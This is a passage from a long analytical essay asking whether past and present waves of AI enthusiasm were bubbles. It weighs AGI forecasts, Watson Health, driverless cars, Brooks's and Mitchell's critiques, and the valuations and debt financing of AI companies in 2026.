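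The researcher Carl Shulman objected at the time that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other able people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing had similar estimates, and admitted that this was probably a biased sample. That is a weak defence of the range, but the forecasts behind it were fairly accurate. He expected the fastest computers to reach about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020, and the fastest that year reached a little under half that speed. He thought that algorithms would then be the main obstacle, and guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) and related methods would be able to do the job of the cortex in an AGI. Researchers soon dropped deep belief networks, but related methods produced most of the progress that followed.

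At the end of 2011 he added a forecast with a firmer deadline. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had trained systems for each skill, but only separately. The closest match, DeepMind's Gato, came in 2022 and still lacked hearing.

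### The 2012 roadmap

The roadmap that AGI researchers began in Tennessee in 2009 and published in 2012 contains no dates. Instead, Adams and colleagues drew a map with two axes. One follows the stages of a child's thinking, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows how far the child learns from other people and from a culture's tools, such as books. The researchers placed their test scenarios on this map and left each team to choose its own route.

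In the reading scenario, a machine works through the primary-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children. It has to connect a picture book's pictures with its words, and later to judge an author's purpose and look for misinformation. The language models of 2026 can do all of this with much harder texts. They also easily handle a task from the preschool scenario in which Sam sees Ben put a red ball in a red box, Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The machine must then say where Sam will think the ball is.

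Other preschool tasks need a body. In one, a teacher moves the robot's limbs into a pose, and the robot must stand up normally and then repeat the pose from memory. The hardest physical scenario comes from a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the roadmap's version, the robot knocks, explains itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It should also improvise sensibly if, for example, a lid is missing, since a drip pot works without one but a percolator doesn't. Robots had done parts of this by 2025, when the company Physical Intelligence showed one tidying kitchens it had never seen. None is widely recognised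 as having passed the whole test.

Child development turned out to be a poor guide to the order in which machines would acquire abilities. Most ten-year-olds can make coffee after a week's practice, as the roadmap points out, but machines were proving new theorems before they could reliably make coffee. The researchers had partly allowed for this by not ranking the abilities, because different teams pursued them in different orders. But they expected deep-learning researchers to begin with perception and movement and reach language later, and those teams achieved fluent language well before they had a robot that could manage in an unfamiliar kitchen.

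The roadmap also gives a rough measure of progress, based on 14 areas of competence that include memory, planning, emotion and the control of a body. It describes doing well on tasks from a quarter of the areas, in several scenarios, as "interesting" progress, half as very substantial progress, and 90 percent as close to the goal. A generous reader could credit a language model of 2026 with seven areas, or half: reasoning, communication, quantitative skill, planning, creation, social interaction and the modelling of other minds. That count is easy to dispute because the roadmap never specified the tests or the pass marks. A reader who required a physical demonstration in each area would count far fewer.

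### What later researchers used

Siri reached hundreds of millions of people, and neuroscientists still use the Human Brain Project's atlas. The designs for general intelligence produced much less of lasting use. The systems that have come closest to human-level AI are large neural networks, which their builders did not develop from Novamente, CALO, Numenta's software or Markram's simulated tissue.

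The AI agents of 2026 combine a language model with a separate memory, a planner and a set of tools, much like the old diagrams of cognitive architectures. Goertzel makes a similar connection when he predicts assistants with "genuine cognitive architecture", including a long-term memory and a working memory. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the older work influenced these agents, because a program that works on a task for several days needs somewhere to keep notes, and developers could have recognized that without reading the literature of 2007.

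The goal and the people mattered more than the projects and dates. Legg wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew did not mention AGI in their papers because they feared colleagues would call them cranks. The next year he co-founded DeepMind, a company whose stated aim was AGI. He brought the definition of intelligence he had worked out with Hutter, which scores an agent by its average reward across all possible environments, weighted as in AIXI. In 2011 he said that human-level AI would be close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and transfer its understanding between them. The neural networks that made such work possible came from researchers outside the AGI movement, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and would probably have arrived without it. But without the movement, it might have taken much longer for a well-funded company to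 pursue AGI openly.

### A wave with little money in it

Judged by its forecasts, the wave was only partly a bubble. Voss and Markram were wrong, and their wording included no conditions that would excuse them. Goertzel did attach conditions, so he did not clearly fail, but he gets no credit either. Kurzweil and Legg could still be right, and they had more readers than Voss. Many AGI researchers, including those who worked on the roadmap, gave no date, so this record covers only a handful of people, as it did in the 1960s.

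Judged by funding, there was no boom and bust. DARPA's programme cost about $30 million a year when AI was supposedly out of favour, while the AI industry of 1988 had been worth billions. Novamente had three full-time staff. The Human Brain Project averaged about €61 million a year, but nearly all of that came after 2011 and paid for neuroscience. It received only 61 percent of what it had expected, and Frégnac feared that a failure to evaluate it honestly could bring neuroscience its own version of an AI winter. AGI itself had too little funding for a collapse to be possible, so we can infer almost nothing from the absence of a winter about whether the enthusiasm was justified.

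There is even less evidence to apply the price test to. Investors could not buy shares in a roadmap or a government programme, and the AGI companies were too small and too few to form a market. The best-known investment of the period was the $24 million put into Siri, whose backers found a buyer within three years.

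## Did the first decade of deep learning, 2012 to 2021, end in a bust?

Deep learning did not go bust, but two of the most heavily promoted AI ventures of its first decade went badly. IBM sold its Watson health business for far less than it had spent on it, and carmakers missed their dates for driverless cars. By 2018 several commentators expected a new AI winter. Researchers instead found that neural networks kept improving as they grew, and more money came into the field.

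### What changed in 2012

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. To train a network to recognise cats, a program shows it a labelled photograph, compares its output with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This is straightforward with one layer of weights, but with several layers each weight affects the output through many paths, so it is hard to tell which weights caused a mistake. *Backpropagation*, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in a 1986 article, works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error.

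Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 0.6 when the right answer is 1. Backpropagation calculates that raising weight A by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.002, while raising weight B by the same amount would lower it by 0.001. The program therefore raises A a little, lowers B by half as much, and adjusts every other weight in the same way before going on to the next photograph. This lets the network learn to recognize cats without anyone writing rules about features such as whiskers or ears.

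By 1996 a network of this kind was reading handwritten digits in commercial cheque-reading machines, according to Communications of the ACM. Harder problems than telling ten digits apart needed far more examples and calculation. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits the breakthrough to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The chips were graphics processors, designed for video games, which do thousands of multiplications at once. The best-known dataset, ImageNet, had more than a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the next-best team.

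Specialists in vision, speech and translation had each developed their own tools. Over the next few years, the same method of training many-layered networks on many examples with backpropagation beat those tools in one field after another, and then worked for playing Go and predicting protein shapes. Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* that AI's surprises were suddenly coming "on the upside". Each trained network still did one job, so none was a general machine. But the method's success across these fields suggested that researchers might reach generality through a single way of learning, without first designing a whole mind as the AGI groups of the previous decade had tried to do.

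DeepMind's work on Atari games had the same strength and limitation. One network design learned dozens of games from only the screen and the score, but it had to start from scratch on each. It therefore met only half of Legg's 2011 standard, which also called for transfer between games. In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio was still complaining that machines "learn in a very narrow way" (Mind Matters, 2019).

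### AGI becomes a company goal

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for about $500 million. One of the world's richest companies now owned a lab working toward human-level AI, a goal that most AGI researchers had recently kept out of their papers.

The purchase doesn't show that Google's managers thought AGI was near. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were spending billions on acquisitions and research teams because neural networks improved products they already sold. DeepMind was an expensive exception, and *AI Winter Sets In* puts its cost to Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $570 million as of 2018.

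Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges. They feared that a single company might control advanced AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made AGI its explicit purpose and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Training larger networks soon cost more than OpenAI could expect from donations, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

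### Watson in health care

IBM's Watson beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching millions of documents for phrases statistically similar to the clue. IBM then tried to build a medical business under the Watson name. It launched Watson Health in early 2015 and spent $4 billion on acquisitions, according to HIStalk's *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022). The largest were Truven Health Analytics, for $2.6 billion, and Merge Healthcare, for $1 billion, according to DOTmed's *IBM has sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health*.

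The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on a Watson project and then abandoned it. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that the centre had also bypassed its university's purchasing rules. In April 2019 IBM stopped developing its drug-discovery tools because they sold poorly. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the health business's data and analytics assets to an investment firm. ITPro's *IBM to sell off Watson Health assets* cites Bloomberg as putting the price at more than $1 billion. If the price was close to $1 billion, IBM got back about a quarter of what it had paid for acquisitions alone. An analyst told AIwire (2022) that the unit had passed $1 billion in revenue, partly from the companies IBM had bought, but never made a profit.

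The answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue is already written down somewhere, but the best treatment for a particular cancer patient may not be. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* found that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who laboriously told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The same kind of labour made expert systems so costly in the 1980s. Watson's failure is therefore only weak evidence about deep learning, though it is good evidence about IBM's marketing.

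### Driverless cars, promised and delivered

Driverless cars are a fairer test, because they rely on deep learning to recognise what is around them. Google was testing its cars on public roads by 2010, more than twenty years after DARPA abandoned its own autonomous vehicle. In 2015 Musk said a fully autonomous Tesla would arrive in 2018. General Motors gave a date of 2019 and Ford gave 2021, according to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. In 2019 Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

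The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of twenty such predictions that executives had made by 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

A self-driving car that drives well on an ordinary day can still fail in the rare situations that cause accidents. In 2018 Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that a launch in the early 2020s would require interventions by safety drivers to fall by more than 60 percent every year. The actual fall was about 20 percent in some years and less than 10 percent in others. Cutting interventions to a thousandth of their starting level takes seven or eight years at 60 percent a year, but 31 years at 20 percent.

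In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2022 *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) described a once red-hot industry that had lost its way. GM's subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until late 2023, when it suspended them after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. GM closed the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

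Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, kept going. *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026), a survey for German investors, counts 15 American metropolitan areas where Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver, compared with eight cities for Tesla and one for Amazon's Zoox. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

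Waymo's safety record is also good. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These are Waymo's own figures, but only a large error in the comparison could account for the whole difference.

This still falls somewhat short of what the carmakers promised, a car that people could own and that needed no human help. Waymo's remote staff advise cars that get stuck, and the company pays gig workers for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested human confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. Empty trips are another expense. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides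 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

### The winter that critics predicted in 2018

The computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, thought the story of a deep-learning revolution was starting to break down with driverless cars. The full essay, published by VentureBeat as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), also cites weaker signs. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, was tweeting less, and Yann LeCun had stopped running Facebook's AI research to become the company's chief AI scientist. Piekniewski inferred that corporate interest was slowly winding down. His forecast can hardly be proved wrong, since he compared it to predicting a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time.

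Piekniewski's technical argument was more precise. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. Later networks used up to 100 times as much computing power but classified images only somewhat better. He asked whether a network a thousand times the size of AlexNet would be qualitatively better, and answered "Apparently not". He thought extra computing power was of little use without at least ten times as much data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.

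He was right that more computing power needs more data, but he overlooked ordinary text as a source of it. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so the text supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label it. In 2017 Google researchers published the *transformer*, a network design that is efficient to train on many chips at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet. It could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task.

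Other observers were more cautious. Fournier-Viger (2018), in *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?*, thought that AI was very useful but that disappointed investors might cut their spending. In January 2020 the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey preferred the term "AI autumn", according to Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* (2020). DeepLearning.AI, Ng's education company, saw little sign of a winter in *AI Winter Sets In*, since AI was already earning significant revenue. The company had an interest in saying so, but it was right. Even so, in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) were still discussing how to prevent another winter in *A Brief History of AI*.

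### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks made more exact predictions than the other sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most of the predictions give a year before which something will not happen. His latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, appeared in August 2026. The table below compares some of his predictions with what had happened by late 2026.

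| Forecast | Brooks's date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had one in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, from 2023 |
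| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context, in general use | 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks knows of no solid demonstration of even one |

Brooks's forecasts about driverless cars were far more accurate than the executives'. But his format favours sceptics, because a "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the technology arrives before the stated date. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every invention would get a nearly perfect score in a period of slow progress, but would learn nothing from the score.

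Brooks also scores some of his predictions generously. He doesn't count the San Francisco service against his 2032 date because people sometimes help the cars, but in August he relaxed this rule for the 50-city forecast and agreed to accept services like Waymo's. Under the relaxed rule, the 2032 forecast would be wrong by eight years. He also takes credit for predicting a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, although language models are deep learning and he admits he had no idea they would be the big thing.

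More recently he has underestimated how fast the taxis would spread. In August he expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026. The next month it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In January he had also written that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. His 50-city forecast still looks safe, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove it wrong.

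### Mitchell's four fallacies, five years on

In 2021, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that confident predictions about AI keep failing because of four mistaken assumptions. The systems of 2025 and 2026 support some of her criticisms much better than others.

Mitchell rejected the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, which would make every impressive program a step towards human-level AI. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Her criticism still applies to programs that do one task, such as Deep Blue, whose chess skill led to little else. But she also included GPT-3 among the supposed steps, and there she was probably wrong. GPT-3 was already much broader than such programs, and developers made the models of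 2026, which write software and prove new theorems, largely by enlarging and further training networks of the same kind.

Mitchell also argued that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines. In 2016 Ng had suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell replied that people are unaware of how much processing goes into seeing, talking or walking down a crowded street. She is still largely right about robots. As of August 2026, Brooks had seen no laboratory robot that could get around a typical cluttered home with steps. But Mitchell also listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and language models now converse fluently.

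Her third target was *wishful mnemonics*, Drew McDermott's 1976 term for names that assume what a researcher has yet to prove. If a programmer calls a piece of code "UNDERSTAND", people may believe it understands. McDermott recommended a name like "G0034" instead. Mitchell's examples include an IBM executive's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and tests of "reading comprehension" that machines passed by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

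This warning still applies as machines improve, because it is about how to interpret evidence. For example, Haigh changed a word or two in a famous puzzle about a game show with three doors, so that switching doors no longer helped. ChatGPT still recommended switching in all six versions. Those mistakes by an early chatbot are little evidence about the models of 2026, but altering a familiar question is still a good way to detect memorised answers. Long, real tasks are a better check, because a shortcut rarely produces a large program that runs.

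Finally, Mitchell doubted that intelligence is all in the brain. Hinton had suggested that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, while the biggest networks at the time had billions. He had also suggested that "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell answered that human thought depends on the body and emotions, and that nobody had shown intelligence could be separated from them.

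Later systems have weakened this argument more than the others. Models without bodies can now do much of the intellectual work that people do at desks. They may well succeed partly because they learned from text written by people with bodies, but the models themselves don't need bodies to do the work. Mitchell's point still holds for physical jobs.

### Failed products in a growing field

The forecast test gives a clear result for driverless cars but not for human-level AI. Carmakers gave dates and missed them, so the enthusiasm for driverless cars from about 2015 to 2021 was a bubble of claims, even though a somewhat different product arrived later. Dated claims about human-level AI were rarer. In 2015 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set a goal of beating human performance in vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years. Facebook had not met it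 by 2025, although Zuckerberg had called it a goal and not a prediction. Researchers surveyed in 2016 mostly gave dates decades away, which nobody can check yet.

Judged by funding, the wave was not a bubble. *The prospect of an AI winter* defines a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI, and no such fall happened between 2012 and 2021. Private investment fell by roughly a quarter in 2022, while driverless-car companies were struggling, but the boom in language models soon reversed the decline. LeCun's change of job was not a sign that companies were losing interest.

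By the price test, IBM and GM clearly overpaid, and each lost billions. But both had large businesses to absorb the loss, and their losses did not spread to AI companies in general. Waymo's price is harder to judge. In January Brooks put its annual revenue at about $350 million and reported that it was considering a stock-market listing at around $100 billion, or nearly 290 times revenue. Only many years of growth could justify that price. Tesla may make that growth harder, since by summer 2026 it was charging about $0.81 a mile, compared with Waymo's $1.36 to $1.43. Waymo's investors could lose money even if its cars keep working well.

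## Is the investment in AI since 2022 a financial bubble?

Nobody can yet show that investors have overpaid for AI, but the prices of late 2026 make sense only if AI companies eventually earn profits many times larger than any they have reported. Several prominent economists doubt that this will happen, and central banks worry about the consequences if profits disappoint, now that debt funds much of the industry's growth. The best evidence against a bubble is how quickly customers' spending on AI has risen.

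### What a share price assumes

Economists judge a share price by the earnings that investors can expect in return. Earnings in the distant future are worth less than earnings next year, so economists discount each year's amount before adding them up:

P = E<sub>1</sub>/(1 + r) + E<sub>2</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>2</sup> + E<sub>3</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>3</sup> + …

E<sub>1</sub> is the expected earnings for next year, E<sub>2</sub> for the year after, and so on, while r is the yearly return investors require for taking the risk. If r is 10 percent, an expected $110 is worth $100 today if it comes in a year, but only about $42 if it comes in ten years. A share's price contains a bubble if it is higher than P. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, their history of technology booms since 1850, Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that this value is easy to work out for a bond with fixed interest and much harder for a new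 company, whose future earnings are guesses.

If earnings grow at a steady rate g forever, the sum simplifies to P = E<sub>1</sub>/(r − g). With r at 10 percent and g at 6 percent, a company is worth 1/0.04 = 25 times next year's earnings. With g at 8 percent, it is worth 50 times those earnings. Two careful investors whose estimates of long-run growth differ by two percentage points can therefore disagree about a price by a factor of two. The formula also overvalues companies that must keep buying equipment, since shareholders never receive the earnings reinvested in the business.

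### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. It raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The shares closed at about $97 on 19 November, the first day of trading, and the Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion. To be worth that much at 25 times earnings, Anthropic would need a profit of about $70 billion a year.

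Anthropic is still far from making that much profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The profit that the price requires is slightly more than the company's entire revenue at that rate. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports a profit margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, but this is an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs.

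Headlines gave a far larger loss. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's net loss for January to September at $104 billion. Most of that came from convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar contracts. When the company's value rises, the shares it may have to hand over are worth more, and accountants record the increase as a loss. No cash has left the business, so the operating figures are a better guide.

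PYMNTS also reports that Anthropic has a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. An investor who bought at a valuation of $1.75 trillion and wants a return of 10 percent a year needs the company to be worth about $2.1 trillion by late 2028. At 25 times earnings, that requires a profit of about $85 billion, or 42 to 45 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic kept 8 cents per dollar in the second quarter of 2026, its only quarter with an operating profit. If investors in 2028 still expect rapid growth and are willing to pay 50 times earnings, half the profit would be enough, and the price looks less extreme.

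OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, which on the same basis requires a profit of $50 billion a year. Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November at $50 billion, so all of its revenue would have to be profit. OpenAI instead loses money, and far more than Anthropic does. OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast.

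Investors struggled to establish even that figure. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), they estimated $70 billion for September by applying OpenAI's reported 70 percent growth to an assumed $40 billion. They also assumed that OpenAI calculates annualised revenue the same way Anthropic does.

Estimates of what the companies are worth differ even more. Before the public offering, the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, less than a tenth of the value implied by the price investors soon paid. The company's market value then ranged from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion within two weeks, although its financial quarter had not ended. Its shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, later fell below $83, and by 3 December were at about $120, 45 percent above the offer price.

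Some prices at the height of the dot-com boom had much less evidence of earnings to support them than Anthropic's $1.75 trillion price. In February 2000 investors valued eToys, an online toy shop, at $7.7 billion, about 257 times its 1999 revenue. It closed thirteen months later. Anthropic's price was about 50 times its revenue for the previous four quarters.

### Can the data centres pay for themselves?

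Most of the industry's investment goes into data centres and the chips inside them. The biggest builders are the *hyperscalers*, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that run computing on a huge scale. In The National Memo's *Expert Warns That AI Bust Is Now Inevitable* (2026), Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University estimates that those four and Oracle will invest about $700 billion in 2026.

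In *bubbel trubbel*, a recorded conversation, Krugman (2026) discussed with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, two former chairs of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whether such spending can pay off. Bernstein said that the industry had invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and planned about $6 trillion through 2030. He estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion in annual revenue to justify the plans, and that it now has slightly less than $300 billion.

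A rough calculation supports him. If $6 trillion of equipment lasts six years, it loses $1 trillion of value a year. A 10 percent return on the investment adds $600 billion, so customers would have to pay $1.6 trillion a year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. The same calculation for the first $1 trillion gives about $267 billion a year, a little less than the industry's present revenue. Running costs would still leave a comparatively modest shortfall. The alarming gap is between today's revenue and the revenue needed to justify the plans for 2030, and companies can cut those plans if sales disappoint.

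AI companies can't cut all of their planned spending, because many have already signed contracts. Anthropic's revised prospectus lists commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annual revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) finds the company's accounts generally impressive but concludes that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for it to recoup its commitments.

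#### How long a chip lasts

Bernstein assumed that chips wear out in five to six years. The Delft economist Servaas Storm argued in 2025 that they may be economically obsolete in two or three, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. A shorter lifespan would greatly reduce reported profits. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of about $17 billion a year. Over three years, the annual expense is about $33 billion. If the company earns $30 billion a year before this expense, it reports a $13 billion profit with the six-year lifespan and a $3 billion loss with the three-year one.

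Customers' choices may determine which estimate is closer. Furman said that older models are already good enough for most purposes, much as most drivers have no use for a car that does 1,000 miles an hour. If people keep using older and smaller models, companies may be able to run them on older chips for longer. But those customers would also have less reason to pay for the newest models, which the industry's plans depend on selling.

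#### Borrowing

At first the hyperscalers paid for data centres with cash from their other businesses. In 2026 most of them have spent more cash than those businesses produced, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the European Central Bank's November review. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

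The ECB estimates that at the end of June the large technology companies had over $4 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, considerably more than their recorded debt. It also found that much of their borrowing falls due after the chips it paid for will have lost their value. Such a company still has to repay the old loan while it buys replacements.

#### Suppliers that finance their customers

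Realtid adds that chipmakers often finance the companies that buy their chips. Similarly, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. The investment was sensible if the AI company then sells $15 billion of services to hospitals and banks, but if it sells only $2 billion, the chipmaker's sales gave a false impression of demand. Outsiders see the same $10 billion of sales in either case, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

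### The warnings

Central banks have given increasingly specific warnings without declaring a bubble. The ECB says current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and compares the rapid turn to debt with both the dot-com boom and the American mortgage boom of the 2000s. It says investors could be disappointed by tighter financing or by cheaper models that undercut the current leaders. The Bank of England still considered valuations "stretched" on some measures in late November, after several weeks of falling prices, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also warned that a debt-financed AI boom threatens markets around the world, Realtid reports.

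These institutions are supposed to prepare for trouble, so they warn about risks that may never materialise. Their reports are good evidence that a fall in AI shares would do more damage than it would have two years ago, because losses would now reach bondholders, investment funds and lenders. The reports are weaker evidence that earnings will disappoint, which the central banks don't claim to know.

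Some economists make that prediction. Storm expects AI to raise productivity only slightly and briefly, far too little to justify the spending. Bernstein and Ryan Cummings wrote in October 2025 that AI shares were more likely than not in a bubble. They repeated the judgement in July 2026 in *Updating our AI Bubble Call*, on Bernstein's blog. AI-related shares had risen by about 25 percent since October, but Bernstein and Cummings thought the gap between spending and profits had widened. Krugman is inclined to agree because of the dot-com years, when the internet proved very important but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain.

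Share prices began to fall soon afterwards. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index reached a record on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had lost 18 percent, or about $8.7 trillion, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq's gains for the year*. Investors were asking for evidence of returns on AI spending. They were also worried about the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that newly elected governors might slow data centre construction.

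The index then recovered some of the loss. It closed on 4 December at 24,186.78, up 4.1 percent for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). That was about 12 percent below the October record. The Nasdaq's 77 percent fall in the dot-com crash took two and a half years, so a mild decline in the first two months does not rule out a similar crash.

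### Evidence that the demand is real

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that revenue came from businesses that tried the product and then bought more. By September, over 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, compared with about 950 a year earlier, and around 250 had spent at least $10 million. The company's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year before were now spending roughly nine times as much.

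The growth has also become less expensive. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in those nine months. That implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Revenue grew thirteenfold, so revenue per dollar of this spending rose from about 58 cents to $1.77. A company that was only buying sales at a loss, as eToys did, would not show this pattern.

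Public use of AI has also spread quickly. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in that magazine, says that about 30 percent of Americans use AI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, five times the share who used smartphones, the internet or electricity at a comparable stage. The comparison with electricity somewhat favors AI, because electricity needed wires to every house, whereas nearly everyone who tried ChatGPT already owned a phone or computer. The 30 percent also includes many people who pay nothing for AI.

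AI companies behave as though computing is scarce. Anthropic planned to expand its capacity further even after committing hundreds of billions of dollars to it. But such contracts reflect the demand a company expects from its customers. Sceptics question those expectations, and the builders of surplus railways had also expected customers.

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed recently, from about 146 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47 percent between the second and third. Growth of 47 percent in three months would still be very good for almost any company, and AI revenue has so far tended to beat forecasts. But Anthropic had already put its annualised revenue at $65 billion at the end of July, only slightly below the third-quarter rate of $68 billion. Unless the two figures measure different things, most of the quarter's growth came in its first few weeks. PYMNTS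 reports that investors have cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation.

Furman also doubts the critics because he once wrongly called Tesla a bubble. In April 2017 Tesla became more valuable than Ford or General Motors, though it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000 percent, so even a severe crash would not make him right. His mistake shows that a price can look absurd next to current sales and still turn out to be low, though one such case is hardly evidence about AI.

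### Four conditions for a technology bubble

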